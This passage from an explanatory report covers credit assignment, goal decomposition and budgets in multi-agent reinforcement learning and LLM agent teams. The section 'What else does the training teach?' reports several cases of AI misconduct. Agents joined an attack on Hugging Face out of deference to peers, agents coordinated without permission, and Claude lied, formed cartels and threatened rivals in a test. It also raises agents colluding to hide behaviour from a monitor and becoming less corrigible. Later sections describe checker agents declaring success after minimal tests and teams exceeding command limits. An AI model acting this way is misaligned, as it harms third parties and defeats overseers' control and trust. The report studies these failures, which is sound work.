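| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is 8, when both agents choose A. But agents begin by exploring roughly at random. Against a random partner, A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33 on average, while B and C each earn (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. A is better than the other actions only if the partner chooses it more than 3/8 of the time, and a random partner chooses it 1/3 of the time. So each agent starts to avoid A, which makes A even worse for the other.

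Son and colleagues had agents explore this game entirely at random for 20,000 steps. VDN and QMIX both ended with choices worth 0.

VDN fails because it uses a sum. If all nine pairs of actions come up equally often, the best-fitting sum ranks each agent's actions by their average values, which puts A last. QMIX fails because a monotonic function can't represent a game in which A is an agent's best reply to A and its worst reply to B. QMIX learned a value of about 0 for the pairs without A and about −8 for every pair that includes A, which is the average of those five pairs' true values (one 8 and four −12s).

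Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, attribute the failure to the equal weight that QMIX gives every pair, which they argue favours accuracy on the many poor pairs over accuracy on the one good pair. That can't be the whole explanation here, because a table with 8 for the best pair and −6 everywhere else is also monotonic and fits the game better than the table QMIX learned, with a total squared error of 288 against 320. QMIX could have represented the right choice but did not find it. A probably dropped to the bottom of each agent's ranking early on, and training then found the best fit for that ranking.

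COMA has the same problem. Its baseline is the same for all of an agent's actions, so subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank. If both agents choose at random, the average credit is −0.89 for A and 0.44 for each of the others. Good credit assignment measures what an agent's action contributed given what its partner did, but it doesn't make the two agents try A together.

Later methods no longer require the individual scores to reproduce the whole table. QTRAN, by Son and colleagues, learns the true joint values separately. It then fits individual scores whose sum equals the true value for the best joint action and is at least the true value for every other. In the game above, the sum was 8.00 when both agents chose A, and about 6.1 when agent 1 chose A and agent 2 chose B, although that pair actually earns −12. This error is harmless because the agents only need the sum to be highest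 at the best joint action.

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic function but gives some errors more weight than others. One version gives full weight to errors on joint actions that the current table undervalues and a small weight to all others. Rashid and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a small enough weight always leads to the right choice. *QPLEX* (2020) also recovers the 8.

The same problem appears in less artificial tasks. Son and colleagues tested predators that received a reward of 1 for catching prey together and a penalty if one of them caught it alone. With four predators and a high penalty, those trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey. Those trained with QTRAN did better, although one of its two versions also failed at the highest penalty. In StarCraft, Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN performed poorly because its conditions are hard to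 meet in practice. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that more recent methods often outperform it.

### Training teams of language models

A team of language-model agents is often judged only once, at the end, for example on whether its answer to a maths problem is correct. Research on how to divide the credit among the agents has barely begun. A survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), counts 21 methods for reasoning by a single model, 31 for agents that use tools or work over many turns, and only 4 for teams.

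Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of agents in which a thinker writes notes on a maths problem and a solver then answers it. If both receive the same reward, the thinker can free-ride, because it earns the full reward for useless notes whenever the solver succeeds anyway. Their method, CCPO, estimates a difference reward for each agent, so the thinker gets credit only if the solver succeeds with the notes and fails without them.

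They also tested SEPO, in which the agents evaluate themselves and each other. SEPO limits how much these evaluations count, so that the correctness of the answer still matters most. Explicit credit often improved the pairs' results, especially on the MATH500 benchmark and on several kinds of problems unlike those in training. The gains varied between models and problem sets, so they don't show that one method is generally better. A pair that works in a fixed order is also very different from an orchestrator that manages dozens of subagents.

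In *LangMARL* (2026), a central critic reads the record of the whole task and writes an assessment of what each agent contributed. A separate component then uses the assessment to revise that agent's policy, which is also text. As in COMA, the critic is used only during training. Unlike a number, a written assessment can explain what went wrong. But the critic infers each agent's effect from the record, whereas CCPO checks it by removing the agent.

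Developers of the largest models also train agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator. Anderson (2026) notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this is the only kind of team training that appears in public information. He wrote the analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI.

It is not obvious how to reward each agent in such a team. Suppose an orchestrator needs the publication date of a report but sends a subagent to look up the wrong report. If the subagent's reward depends on its assignment, it gets full reward for finding a date the team can't use. If its reward depends on the team's answer, it loses reward because of the orchestrator's mistake. Under a difference reward, it gets zero because the team would have failed without it too. For the orchestrator, comparing the team's results with and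 without it would credit it with everything the team achieves, because nobody else hands out work. Comparing its division of the work with another division would be more informative.

### What else does the training teach?

A reward can also encourage habits the designer did not intend. Anderson discusses this for three kinds of training, and the evidence differs greatly among them.

Cooperative training may teach agents to defer to each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently joined in an attack on the company Hugging Face, and at least one of them cited its peers' participation in its reasoning as a reason to continue. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training played an important role in this deference, but that explanation does not come from a published comparison. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, though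 Anderson can only presume that they had similar training. He would be less worried if subagent training explained most of the behaviour than if agents learned it as a generally useful strategy. He also conjectures that limits on message length will push agents towards shorthand that people find harder to read.

Anderson predicts that agents rewarded for their individual contributions will free-ride, claim credit for other agents' work and hide their own so that nobody can steal it, but he reports no observed cases. For example, research agents that can see each other's changes to a shared program might disguise their best ideas. His free-riding prediction is the least convincing, because Li and colleagues introduced individual credit partly to prevent free-riding under a shared reward. The risk of false claims probably depends on how the designer measures contribution. An agent can try to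 impress a critic that reads a transcript or a peer that evaluates it, but it gains nothing from boasting if the designer reruns the task without it and compares the results.

The best evidence concerns exploitation. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. When it removed both for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Removing a suspected cause is a stronger test than explaining an incident afterwards, although Anderson's account does not separate the effects of the two kinds of training. The result also doesn't directly show what competitive training does, because the competition was in the test. Anderson's expectation that agents trained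 to compete would seek power over one another is therefore still conjecture, as is his concern that agents trained to resist exploitation will hold on to their current goal more firmly and become less corrigible.

Anderson doubts that it would be enough to have another language model watch for such behaviour during training and lower the reward when it appears. As long as the behaviour raises the reward, agents have a reason to learn subtler versions of it, or even to collude in hiding it from that model.

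### When the team goal changes

Suppose a city has self-driving cars that each minimise their own passenger's journey time, and it now also wants lower emissions. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, studied how to adapt the existing rewards instead of designing new ones. In their scheme, each agent's new reward is a weighted mixture of all the agents' original rewards:

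new rᵢ = w₁ᵢr₁ + w₂ᵢr₂ + … + wₙᵢrₙ.

Training adjusts the weights to improve the new team goal. Normally the weights on any one original reward must add up to 1, so that mixing redistributes reward without creating or destroying it. An optional penalty keeps the mixture close to the original rewards.

Their traffic test had four drivers and a shortcut. Without the shortcut, each journey takes 65 minutes. With it, each driver saves time by taking it whatever the others do, but when all four take it, every journey takes 80 minutes. Kwon and colleagues trained the drivers on four different team goals: total journey time, equal journey times, both together, and carbon emissions. Drivers trained on a goal scored best on that goal in every case except journey time, where those trained on time and equality together did better than those trained on time alone. The emissions goal led to longer journeys.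 In the invented scenario, trees offset the cars' emissions, and the route through the shortcut had two trees while the others had one each, so the goal favoured sending more cars through the shortcut even if this made journeys longer.

In a second test, seven agents earned rewards for eating apples, which grew only if some of the agents cleaned a nearby river. When each agent's reward was the group's total, two or three cleaned constantly while the others ate. Mixing the agents' rewards to promote both a high total and equality produced a similar total, distributed much more evenly. Agents trained this way also did best on average with unfamiliar partners, and Kwon and colleagues suspect this was because the agents had learned to take turns. The researchers did only three training runs for each condition.

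Mixing rewards can't lead agents to every combination of choices. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents chooses how far to cooperate, from 0 to 1. Selfish agents both choose 0, and the best choice for the pair is 0.5 each. If the weights must add up to 1, mixing can bring both agents to 0.5 or below, or both to 0.5 or above, but not one to 0.2 and the other to 0.8. If the scheme may also discard some of the reward, it can reach every combination.

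A team whose members all receive G is the hardest to adapt in this way. Any weighted average of identical rewards is the same reward, so mixing changes nothing, and discarding part of it only scales it down. The designer has to write a new G and train the agents on it.

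## How can a team goal be divided so that the parts add up?

When the team goal is a condition rather than a number, people can divide it by giving each agent a smaller condition to meet. If T is the team goal and L₁ to Lₙ are the local goals, the division has to satisfy

if L₁ and L₂ and … and Lₙ all hold, then T holds.

Four strips satisfy this rule if they cover the field without leaving a lane between them. But the rule is not enough. If every drone's local goal were "the whole field is on the map", the rule would hold trivially, yet no drone could achieve its goal alone. So each agent must also be able to observe and control whatever its goal depends on. For example, a drone that has to wait for the mist to clear needs a way to detect when it has cleared.

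### One robot opens a door for another

Suppose a warehouse has a fire door with an alarm. Robot 1 can press a button that switches the alarm off, and robot 2 should then go through the door and fetch a parcel. Robot 2 can push the door open at any time, but the alarm sounds if robot 1 hasn't pressed the button.

Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe such tasks with a reward machine, which is a chart of the stages of a task. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a list of events, and a rule for which event leads from which state to which. The team earns a reward of 1 when the task reaches a final state and nothing before that. The machine for the door task is

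state 0 (start) → *button* → state 1 (alarm off) → *parcel* → state 2 (done).

The event *parcel* leads nowhere from state 0, so a team that fetches the parcel first does not complete the task.

To divide the task, the designer gives each robot a list of the events that it will know about. Every event must be on at least one list. A program then works out each robot's own machine, called a projection:

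1. It merges any two states that are connected by an event missing from the robot's list, because the robot can't tell them apart.
2. If the same event now leads from one merged state to two different states, it merges those two as well.
3. It marks a merged state as final if it contains a final state of the original machine.

Suppose robot 1's list contains only *button*, and robot 2's contains both *button* and *parcel*. Robot 1's list lacks *parcel*, the event that connects states 1 and 2, so those states merge and its machine has only one step, pressing the button. Robot 2's machine keeps all three states, so robot 2 waits for the button to be pressed and then fetches the parcel.

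The program tests the division by running the two machines side by side. An event on both lists has to move both machines at once, while an event on one list moves only that machine. The division passes if the combined machine is bisimilar to the original, which means that each can match every step the other can take and that they finish together. Here the combined machine allows *button* and then *parcel*, just like the original. Neary and colleagues prove that whenever a division passes,

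R(ξ) = 1 if and only if Rᵢ(ξᵢ) = 1 for every agent i.

Here ξ is the sequence of events, ξᵢ is the part of it that is on agent i's list, and R and Rᵢ equal 1 when the team's machine and agent i's machine have finished. (The published theorem adds that if the team has not finished, no agent has. That can't be right, since robot 1 finishes its part before robot 2 has fetched anything, but the main result does not need it.)

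The table compares this division with two bad ones.

| Robot 1's list | Robot 2's list | Do the machines together match the original? | Can the robots carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *button* | *button*, *parcel* | Yes | Yes, if robot 1 confirms that it has pressed the button |
| *button* | *parcel* | No | Yes, but possibly in the wrong order |
| nothing | *button*, *parcel* | Yes | No |

In the second row, robot 2 may fetch the parcel before robot 1 presses the button. Both robots then meet their local goals, but the alarm rings. In the third row, robot 2's machine is a copy of the original and robot 1 has nothing to do, so the comparison detects no fault. But nobody has told robot 1 to press the button, and robot 2 can't press it.

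Neary and colleagues rule out the third division by also requiring that, whenever an event has not happened, at least one agent with that event on its list can detect this from its own situation. Robot 1 can detect that it isn't at the button, but robot 2 can't detect where robot 1 is. The agents must also synchronise on shared events, so robot 2 checks with robot 1 before it treats the button as pressed. An agent can therefore observe an event through a teammate's message, but the guarantee then depends on that message arriving.

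Better reasoning can't replace that message. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that an agent can always choose a valid action exactly when any situations it can't tell apart share a valid action. At the fire door, waiting is safe whether the alarm is on or off, but a robot that always waits never fetches the parcel. Heng also gave a language model 40 tasks that involved reading a log of changes and naming the current version of a shared setting. With the last entry hidden, three answers were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right. Longer reasoning, a second agent to check the answer and majority votes all left it close to chance. When Heng added one sentence with the missing fact, the model got all 40 right.

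If a division fails the comparison, the designer can add events to the lists and test again. The test is automatic, but the combined machine can grow quickly with the number of agents because each of its states specifies one state for every agent.

### Training the agents separately

In Neary and colleagues' example, three agents face three coloured barriers. Agent 1 has to reach a goal behind the red barrier, which opens only when agents 2 and 3 stand on a red button together. Agent 1 first presses a yellow button to let agent 2 through, and agent 2 then presses a green button to let agent 3 through. The team's machine has eight states, but agent 1's has only four. They cover pressing the yellow button, waiting for the red barrier to open and walking to the goal, and leave out how the other two agents get onto the red button.

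Each agent can then train alone on its own machine. Whenever the agent is in a position where a shared event could happen, the simulator confirms the event with probability 0.3. The agent therefore learns as if its teammates always did their part after some delay, and it never has to adjust to teammates that are still learning.

The researchers tested the method on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. In one task, ten agents had to meet at one spot and then go to separate goals. Agents with projected machines learned this quickly, but two methods that trained the agents together did not learn it in the time allowed. With two agents, one of those methods did slightly better than projected machines. The researchers did not try a single controller for the three agents in the button task because it would have had to store about two billion values.

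These tests suit the method well because the designer already has a correct machine for the task and no agent's movements affect another's. In a real warehouse, robot 1 may block the corridor and make robot 2 late.

### How likely is the whole team to succeed?

If V is the probability that the team completes its task and Vᵢ is the probability that agent i completes its part, Neary and colleagues show that a correct division gives

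max(0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, Vₙ).

If a team succeeds only when all three of its agents succeed, and each agent succeeds with probability 0.95, the team's probability of success is between 0.85 and 0.95. It is lowest when the agents never fail on the same occasion, because their failure rates then add up, giving 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. It is highest when they always fail together. If their failures are independent, it is 0.95³, or about 0.857, which is close to the worst case.

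The lower limit on the team's probability of success falls quickly as the team grows. For twenty agents that each succeed with probability 0.95, the limit is zero, and even if their failures are independent, the team succeeds with probability only 0.36. To guarantee that a team of ten succeeds with probability 0.95, each agent has to succeed with probability 0.995.

Multiplying the agents' probabilities of success can give the wrong probability for the team, because their failures are often connected. At the fire door, robot 2 can finish its part only if robot 1 has pressed the button, so the team's probability of success is the same as robot 2's. Multiplying would count robot 1's failures twice. The Vᵢ also have to come from the team working together. An agent's success rate in solo training may be too high, because the simulated teammates there always do their part eventually.

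### Missions in temporal logic

Robot engineers often write conditions in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The door task becomes "robot 2 does not fetch the parcel until robot 1 has pressed the button, and robot 2 eventually fetches the parcel". Because such a formula has an exact meaning, a program can check a plan against it.

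In *Decision-Making under Uncertainty for Multi-Robot Systems*, Lacerda, Gautier and colleagues describe a method that divides a mission among robots and plans it at the same time. The mission has several tasks and one safety constraint. Each task must be co-safe, meaning that a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show it is complete, as with "eventually inspect the pump". The safety constraint must hold throughout, as with "never enter the battery room". The method assigns tasks by going through the robots one at a time, and the robots then carry out their plans together.

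Considering the robots in turn keeps the calculation small. Eight robots with 100 possible locations each have 100⁸, or 10¹⁶, joint positions, but only 800 positions if the program counts each robot separately. Dividing the tasks during planning also has an advantage over assigning them first. Two pumps may look close on a map but have a locked gate between them, which the program can detect only when it plans a route. Lacerda and colleagues report tests with up to eight robots.

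The method assumes that the tasks are independent. Inspections of two pumps usually are, but the door task is not, because neither robot can do all of it and the order matters. The safety constraint may also be hard to divide. "Stay out of the battery room" can be given to every robot unchanged, because the team obeys it if each robot does. But "never more than one robot in the corridor" depends on where the robots are at the same moment, which a plan that considers one robot at a time doesn't show.

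In another of the group's methods, robots that share a space plan one at a time. Each robot uses a table of where the robots that planned before it will probably be and when, and ignores those that plan after it. This doesn't give the best possible plans, but Lacerda and colleagues found that it worked well in navigation problems.

Rosen (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains*, argues that temporal logic and reward machines often add structure that makes learning harder in teams. His doctoral research plan would write each robot's task as a combination of end states with AND, OR and NOT, such as "fire out AND NOT wall collapsed". This is easier to read, but it can express the order of events only if the order changes the end state, for example by leaving an alarm ringing. Norms such as "never harm a human" would apply to the team's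 joint behaviour instead of being divided among the robots. They would be ranked in strict order of priority, with the tasks last. The team version is still in progress and has no results yet.

### Promises that depend on other promises

When agents depend on each other, an engineer can write the dependence into their goals. In an assume-guarantee contract, each agent promises a result provided that the others keep stated promises. For the fire door, the contracts could be:

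- Robot 1 promises to press the button within one minute. It assumes that its battery is charged.
- Robot 2 promises to fetch the parcel within five minutes and not to open the door before robot 1 has pressed the button. It assumes that robot 1 presses the button within one minute.

The engineer tests each robot against its own contract, then checks that every assumption follows from another robot's promise or from a known fact, and that the promises together achieve the team goal. If the warehouse later replaces robot 1, only the new robot needs testing. The contracts also show who is at fault when the parcel is late. If robot 1 never pressed the button, robot 2 has kept its contract. (Promises that normally fit together can still clash in circumstances that the engineer did not consider.)

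This reasoning can fail if the promises form a circle. Suppose robot 1 promises to press the button once robot 2 is waiting at the door, and robot 2 promises to go to the door once robot 1 has pressed the button. Each assumption matches a promise, so a careless check would accept the contracts. But both robots can stay where they are forever without breaking their contracts, because neither has to act until the other does.

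Some circular contracts are harmless. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each promises to keep to its own lane at every moment as long as the other has kept to its lane up to then. If both start in the right lanes, neither can be the first to leave without breaking its contract, so neither ever leaves. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out general rules of this kind in the 1990s. The argument works for promises never to do something, because there is a first moment at which an agent breaks such a promise, but it fails for promises to do something eventually, which have no such moment. To repair the contracts for the door, the engineer has to make one promise unconditional, for example by having robot 1 press the button within a minute wherever robot 2 is.

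Teams of language-model agents can get stuck in the same way, for example if a coder waits for a tester's examples while the tester waits for the code. Their contracts also give weaker guarantees, because nobody can prove that a language model will do what its contract requires, and testing can only show how often it does.

### Limits that belong to the whole team

A team-level constraint applies to the whole group, and no agent can check it alone. The safety goal in Srinivasan and colleagues' programming task was a constraint of this kind. Heng gives a simpler example, in which two agents share a budget of 10 and neither has spent anything. Each can see that spending 6 is within the limit, but if both do, they spend 12 in total.

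Heng tested this on *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives three agents different permissions. A Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit or run anything. An Executor edits files and runs commands but sees only a brief. A Verifier reads the requirements and the evidence from the Executor's work, then decides whether the result passes. In one task, the team had 20 command runs in total. Heng used the same language model in every team and ran each arrangement five times.

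| Arrangement | Runs that broke the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | Teams used 57 to 72 commands |
| Live count on display | 4 of 5 | The median fell from 70 to 29 |
| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Every team stopped at exactly 20 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the Executor, 6 for the Verifier | 0 of 5 | Neither agent could use the other's share |

Each command was reasonable by itself, but ordinary teams used about three times the limit. According to Heng, this happened because the limit applied to the whole team and no agent was responsible for it. Agents that check only their own usage can't ensure that the team stays within a shared limit, and showing them the team's total doesn't make any of them responsible for enforcing that limit.

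The first half of this explanation fits the ordinary teams but doesn't fully explain the teams that could see the count. If two agents each check the count before every command, acting at the same moment can take them to 21 commands at most, one over the limit. The median was 29, which suggests that the agents saw they had passed the limit and carried on. They may have cared more about finishing their own parts than about the limit, although the experiment did not test this.

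The teams' work did not suffer when software held them to 20 commands by refusing the 21st. Their average score for partial progress was 0.874 with refusal and 0.860 without it. The evidence is limited, since it comes from one model, five runs per arrangement and a single author at the company Tote AI.

In an earlier trial, the software counted the wrong thing. It enforced a budget in the task's own records, but the limit that mattered was on the commands the team ran. Enforcing the budget made no difference to the results, and teams used between 22 and 67 commands.

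### Quotas, owners and hard checks

Fixed quotas turn the team's limit back into local goals that add up. Each agent can see and control how many commands it uses, and if the Executor stays within its 14 and the Verifier within its 6, the team stays within 20. Quotas also reserve commands for the agent that works last, whereas under a shared limit the Executor can use all 20 before the Verifier starts. The disadvantage is that an Executor that needs a 15th command can't have one, even if the Verifier has used only 2 of its 6.

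Teams with quotas scored 0.960 on average and fully passed in four of five runs, whereas teams with a hard check on the shared total scored 0.874 and passed in two. Heng had also removed a sign-off requirement for the teams with quotas, so this difference doesn't show that quotas are better.

A budget can also have a single owner. In Heng's experiment, the owner was also the hard check, since the same software kept the count and refused further commands. Some teams might appoint a manager agent instead. Heng argues that this is no substitute because a manager is another model with a limited view, and notes that the teams went over budget even with a Planner and a Verifier. But neither of these had the job of approving commands, so the experiment did not test a real budget manager. Such a manager would need an accurate count and the power to refuse commands. Unlike simple software, it could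 still approve a twenty-first command because the reasons sounded good.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, extend budgets to agents that delegate to other agents. Their contracts are not assume-guarantee contracts. Each one sets out an agent's inputs, outputs, resources, time limit and criteria for success. When an agent hands out work, the budgets of its subagents must add up to no more than its own:

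R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ ≤ R of the agent that delegates.

They report that no delegation in their experiments broke this rule. But a correct division of the budget does not always prevent overspending, as Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show with a budget of two payments:

1. The orchestrator gives agents A and B one payment each, and B makes its payment.
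2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a while the orchestrator assumes that A has failed and takes back its unspent payment.
4. B receives this payment and spends it.
5. A's original payment then goes through, so the team has made three payments.

The mistake was to treat silence as proof that no payment had happened. In Zhu and Wang's system, A's share stays charged until reliable evidence shows whether the payment happened. If that evidence never comes, the team permanently loses the share but stays within budget.

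Lost connections also affect the choice between quotas and a shared total. A hard check on the total works only while the agents can reach it. Zhu and Wang prove that each agent needs an exclusive share in advance if the agents are to keep spending while cut off from each other. Without exclusive shares, two agents could both spend the last unit.

A check that runs between actions can also miss overspending when the cost of an action is unknown beforehand. An agent with €1 left can start a call that turns out to cost €3. To prevent this, the system can reserve the call's maximum cost beforehand and refuse the call if too little remains. A limit on command runs doesn't have this problem because each run counts as one. Zhu and Wang tested their design with exhaustive checks of small models and with simulated crashes, but not in a working business.

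### When every pair agrees

Some team-level constraints require the agents' results to be consistent with each other. In Heng's example, three agents work on one steel beam. The design agent converts its length from metres to millimetres. The fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and the cost agent converts inches back to metres. Each conversion looks plausible to the two agents that share it, but after all three, a 1 metre beam is listed as 1.016 metres.

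Heng cites a result from database theory that checking pairs of agents is enough if the links between agents form a tree, such as when every agent shares information only with one orchestrator. If the links form a loop, somebody has to check the whole loop.

Heng tested this with agents that had to match terms from several vocabularies. When each agent saw only one pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 combined results contained a hidden conflict, such as a chain of matches that made two different terms from one vocabulary equivalent. Checking each pair separately found none of these conflicts, but checking the whole network found all nine. A single agent that could see all the vocabularies left no conflicts.

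Repairing the conflicts was less successful. The software reported each faulty chain to every agent on it, and each agent removed its own match. The agents removed 47 matches in total, although one well-chosen removal per conflict would have been enough. The average accuracy score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

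## What should an agent's written assignment say?

A language-model agent usually receives its part of the team goal in a prose message. Neary and colleagues' test can prove that a set of reward machines adds up to the team goal, but no program can prove this for prose messages, so a lot depends on the wording.

Assaad found little earlier research on how to write goals for teams, and proposed four rules for doing so in *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*.

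1. Be clear and specific, so that everyone interprets the goal in the same way. An agent that knows exactly what state it has to reach can compare it with the present state and choose actions that close the gap.
2. Separate local goals from the team goal. Writing one goal for a collective is a different job from writing several for individuals, and a team of people and machines needs both kinds.
3. State times. Agents without common times may finish far apart, and their results may then no longer fit together.
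4. Make completion measurable. When many goals run in parallel, people must be able to tell which ones the agents have achieved, so the answer for each has to be yes or no.

Assaad also supports the first rule with research in which specific goals led to better performance than vague ones. Much of that research is about people, including players of educational computer games, so it doesn't establish how a language model responds to a specific goal.

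In the example for the third rule, one agent returns data after 10 minutes and another after 30. The 20-minute gap may not matter if nothing is changing, but in a safety-critical operation it can make the information unusable. A deadline alone would not close the gap, because both agents could meet a 30-minute deadline with data that are still 20 minutes apart. For two drones watching a grass fire, the assignments should instead specify when both take their pictures, or how old a picture may be.

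### When an agent passes the test but misses the purpose

The fourth rule has a drawback. When an agent's success depends on a yes-or-no test, the easiest way to succeed may be to pass the test without serving its purpose. The drones that photographed a field through mist passed their test this way, because every hectare appeared in a photograph. A more specific test, such as one that also rules out mist and glare, catches only the faults its author thought of.

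Agents that check other agents' work also take this shortcut. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, describes checkers that run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It recommends replacing "make sure it works" with "Run the full test suite and report all failures", and telling the checker to try inputs that ought to fail. This supports Assaad's rule, because the concrete wording leaves less room for a shortcut. But even a full test suite misses faults that none of its tests cover. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

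As with the thermostat, a yes-or-no test also treats a near miss as a complete failure. A drone that has photographed 24 of its 25 hectares can't use such a test to decide whether a partial result is worth delivering.

It seems best for the assignment to keep the test for deciding when a task is finished, but also to state the task's purpose and tell the agent to report any case where the test doesn't match that purpose. This won't stop an agent that is looking for a shortcut, but it does help one that notices a mismatch and would otherwise have no instruction except to pass the test.

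### What builders put in an assignment

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and sends subagents to search the web. At first the lead agent could send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The developers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries.

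The objective and the format match Assaad's first rule, and the format also makes it easier to check that the work is complete. The boundaries go further than the second rule, which separates an agent's goal from the team's but not from other agents' goals. Boundaries matter especially when the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same choice. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a separate branch of the code with the same name.

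Anthropic's research system limits effort instead of setting times, as Assaad would. Its instructions allow one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. An assignment therefore has to state when the agent should give up as well as when it has succeeded. In this system, assignments also had to be complete from the start because the lead agent could not redirect its subagents while they worked.

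*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep a private context. Two of these can occur when one agent delegates to another: "scope distortion", a sharper form of departing from the task as specified, and "delegation without integration", which resembles ignoring another agent's input. Scope distortion is presumably harder to catch when contexts are private, because the receiving agent can't look up the original request. Including the request's original wording in the assignment would let that agent compare the task it was given with the request.

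None of Anthropic's four elements covers what the agent may decide on its own. This omission matters little for an agent that only reads web pages, but a lot for one that can delete files or fly over a hospital. According to experts cited in UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams*, companies will have to define each agent's authority, its access to information and systems, and when a person should step in. Ye and Tan's contracts already include limits on resources and time.

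The assignment should state its purpose because no one can list every limit, as with the flight bookings. Anthropic's similar example, "buy me new shoes", leaves out the size, price and delivery date.

Software can check whether an agent followed some parts of its assignment. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed checks at each handoff that compare the output with the stated requirements, look for missing fields and test whether the agent kept to its role. Published evidence for the role check is limited. These checks can establish that the work served its purpose only if someone has turned that purpose into requirements.

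### Two assignments for a survey drone

Suppose that language models control the four survey drones, so that they can read their assignments. A poor assignment for drone 2 might be:

> Help the other drones to map the field this morning. Be quick, and make sure that the photographs are good.

A better one would be:

> - Purpose: The farmer will use the map to find diseased crops, so discoloured leaves must be visible.
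> - Task: Photograph all 25 hectares of strip 2 and the lane between strips 2 and 3. Send the photographs and their positions to the base station.
> - Time: Take all photographs between 10:00 and 10:40, when the other drones are taking theirs, so that the light is the same.
> - Finished when: The base station confirms that the photographs are sharp and leave no gaps. If they pass this test but mist or glare hides the leaves, report it and do not count the task as finished.
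> - Limits: Stay at least ten metres from other drones, and never fly over the farmhouse.
> - Authority: You may choose your route and retake photographs. You may not take over another strip, even if its drone fails, unless the operator asks you to.
> - Other drones: Drones 1, 3 and 4 photograph strips 1, 3 and 4. Drone 1 also covers the lane between strips 1 and 2.
> - Stop: Return to base when you have finished, at 10:40, when your battery falls to 25%, or when the operator tells you to. Deliver whatever photographs and positions you have.
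> - Questions: Ask the operator. If you get no answer within two minutes, return to base.

The poor assignment breaks all four of Assaad's rules. It gives the team's goal instead of the drone's own, and "this morning" and "good" are vague. Four copies of the same model might all start in the same corner, and the assignment makes no drone responsible for the lanes between the strips.

In the better assignment, the line on authority determines what happens if a drone crashes. The operator has to reassign the missing strip, which takes time but prevents three drones from all flying there at once. For a swarm meant to repair its own gaps, the line would instead allow the drones to take over the strip themselves.

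The longer assignment also takes more work to maintain. If the farmer moves a lane, somebody has to make the same change to both assignments. Otherwise, both drones will photograph the lane or neither will. An agent can also break a written limit. Heng's teams exceeded a limit on commands while the count was on display, so software that the language model can't override should also enforce the ten-metre rule.

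### How often is the assignment to blame?

The best-known evidence on why language-model teams fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Cemri and colleagues. They identified 14 kinds of failure in records of teams working on benchmark tasks such as programming and mathematics. Three people labelled 15 of the records, and their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The full collection of 1,642 records, from seven software frameworks, was too large for people to label, so a language model labelled it. The model's agreement with human labels was 0.77.

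| Category | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), departing from the role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
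| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article presented by Cisco's incubation arm Outshift, attributes roughly a third of the failures in this study to "misaligned goals". That share matches the middle row, but none of the six failures in that row is a conflict between two agents' goals. The most common is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Drifting off the task, at 7.4%, is the closest to a problem with goals. Cemri, Pan and Stoica themselves sum up the category as "communication".

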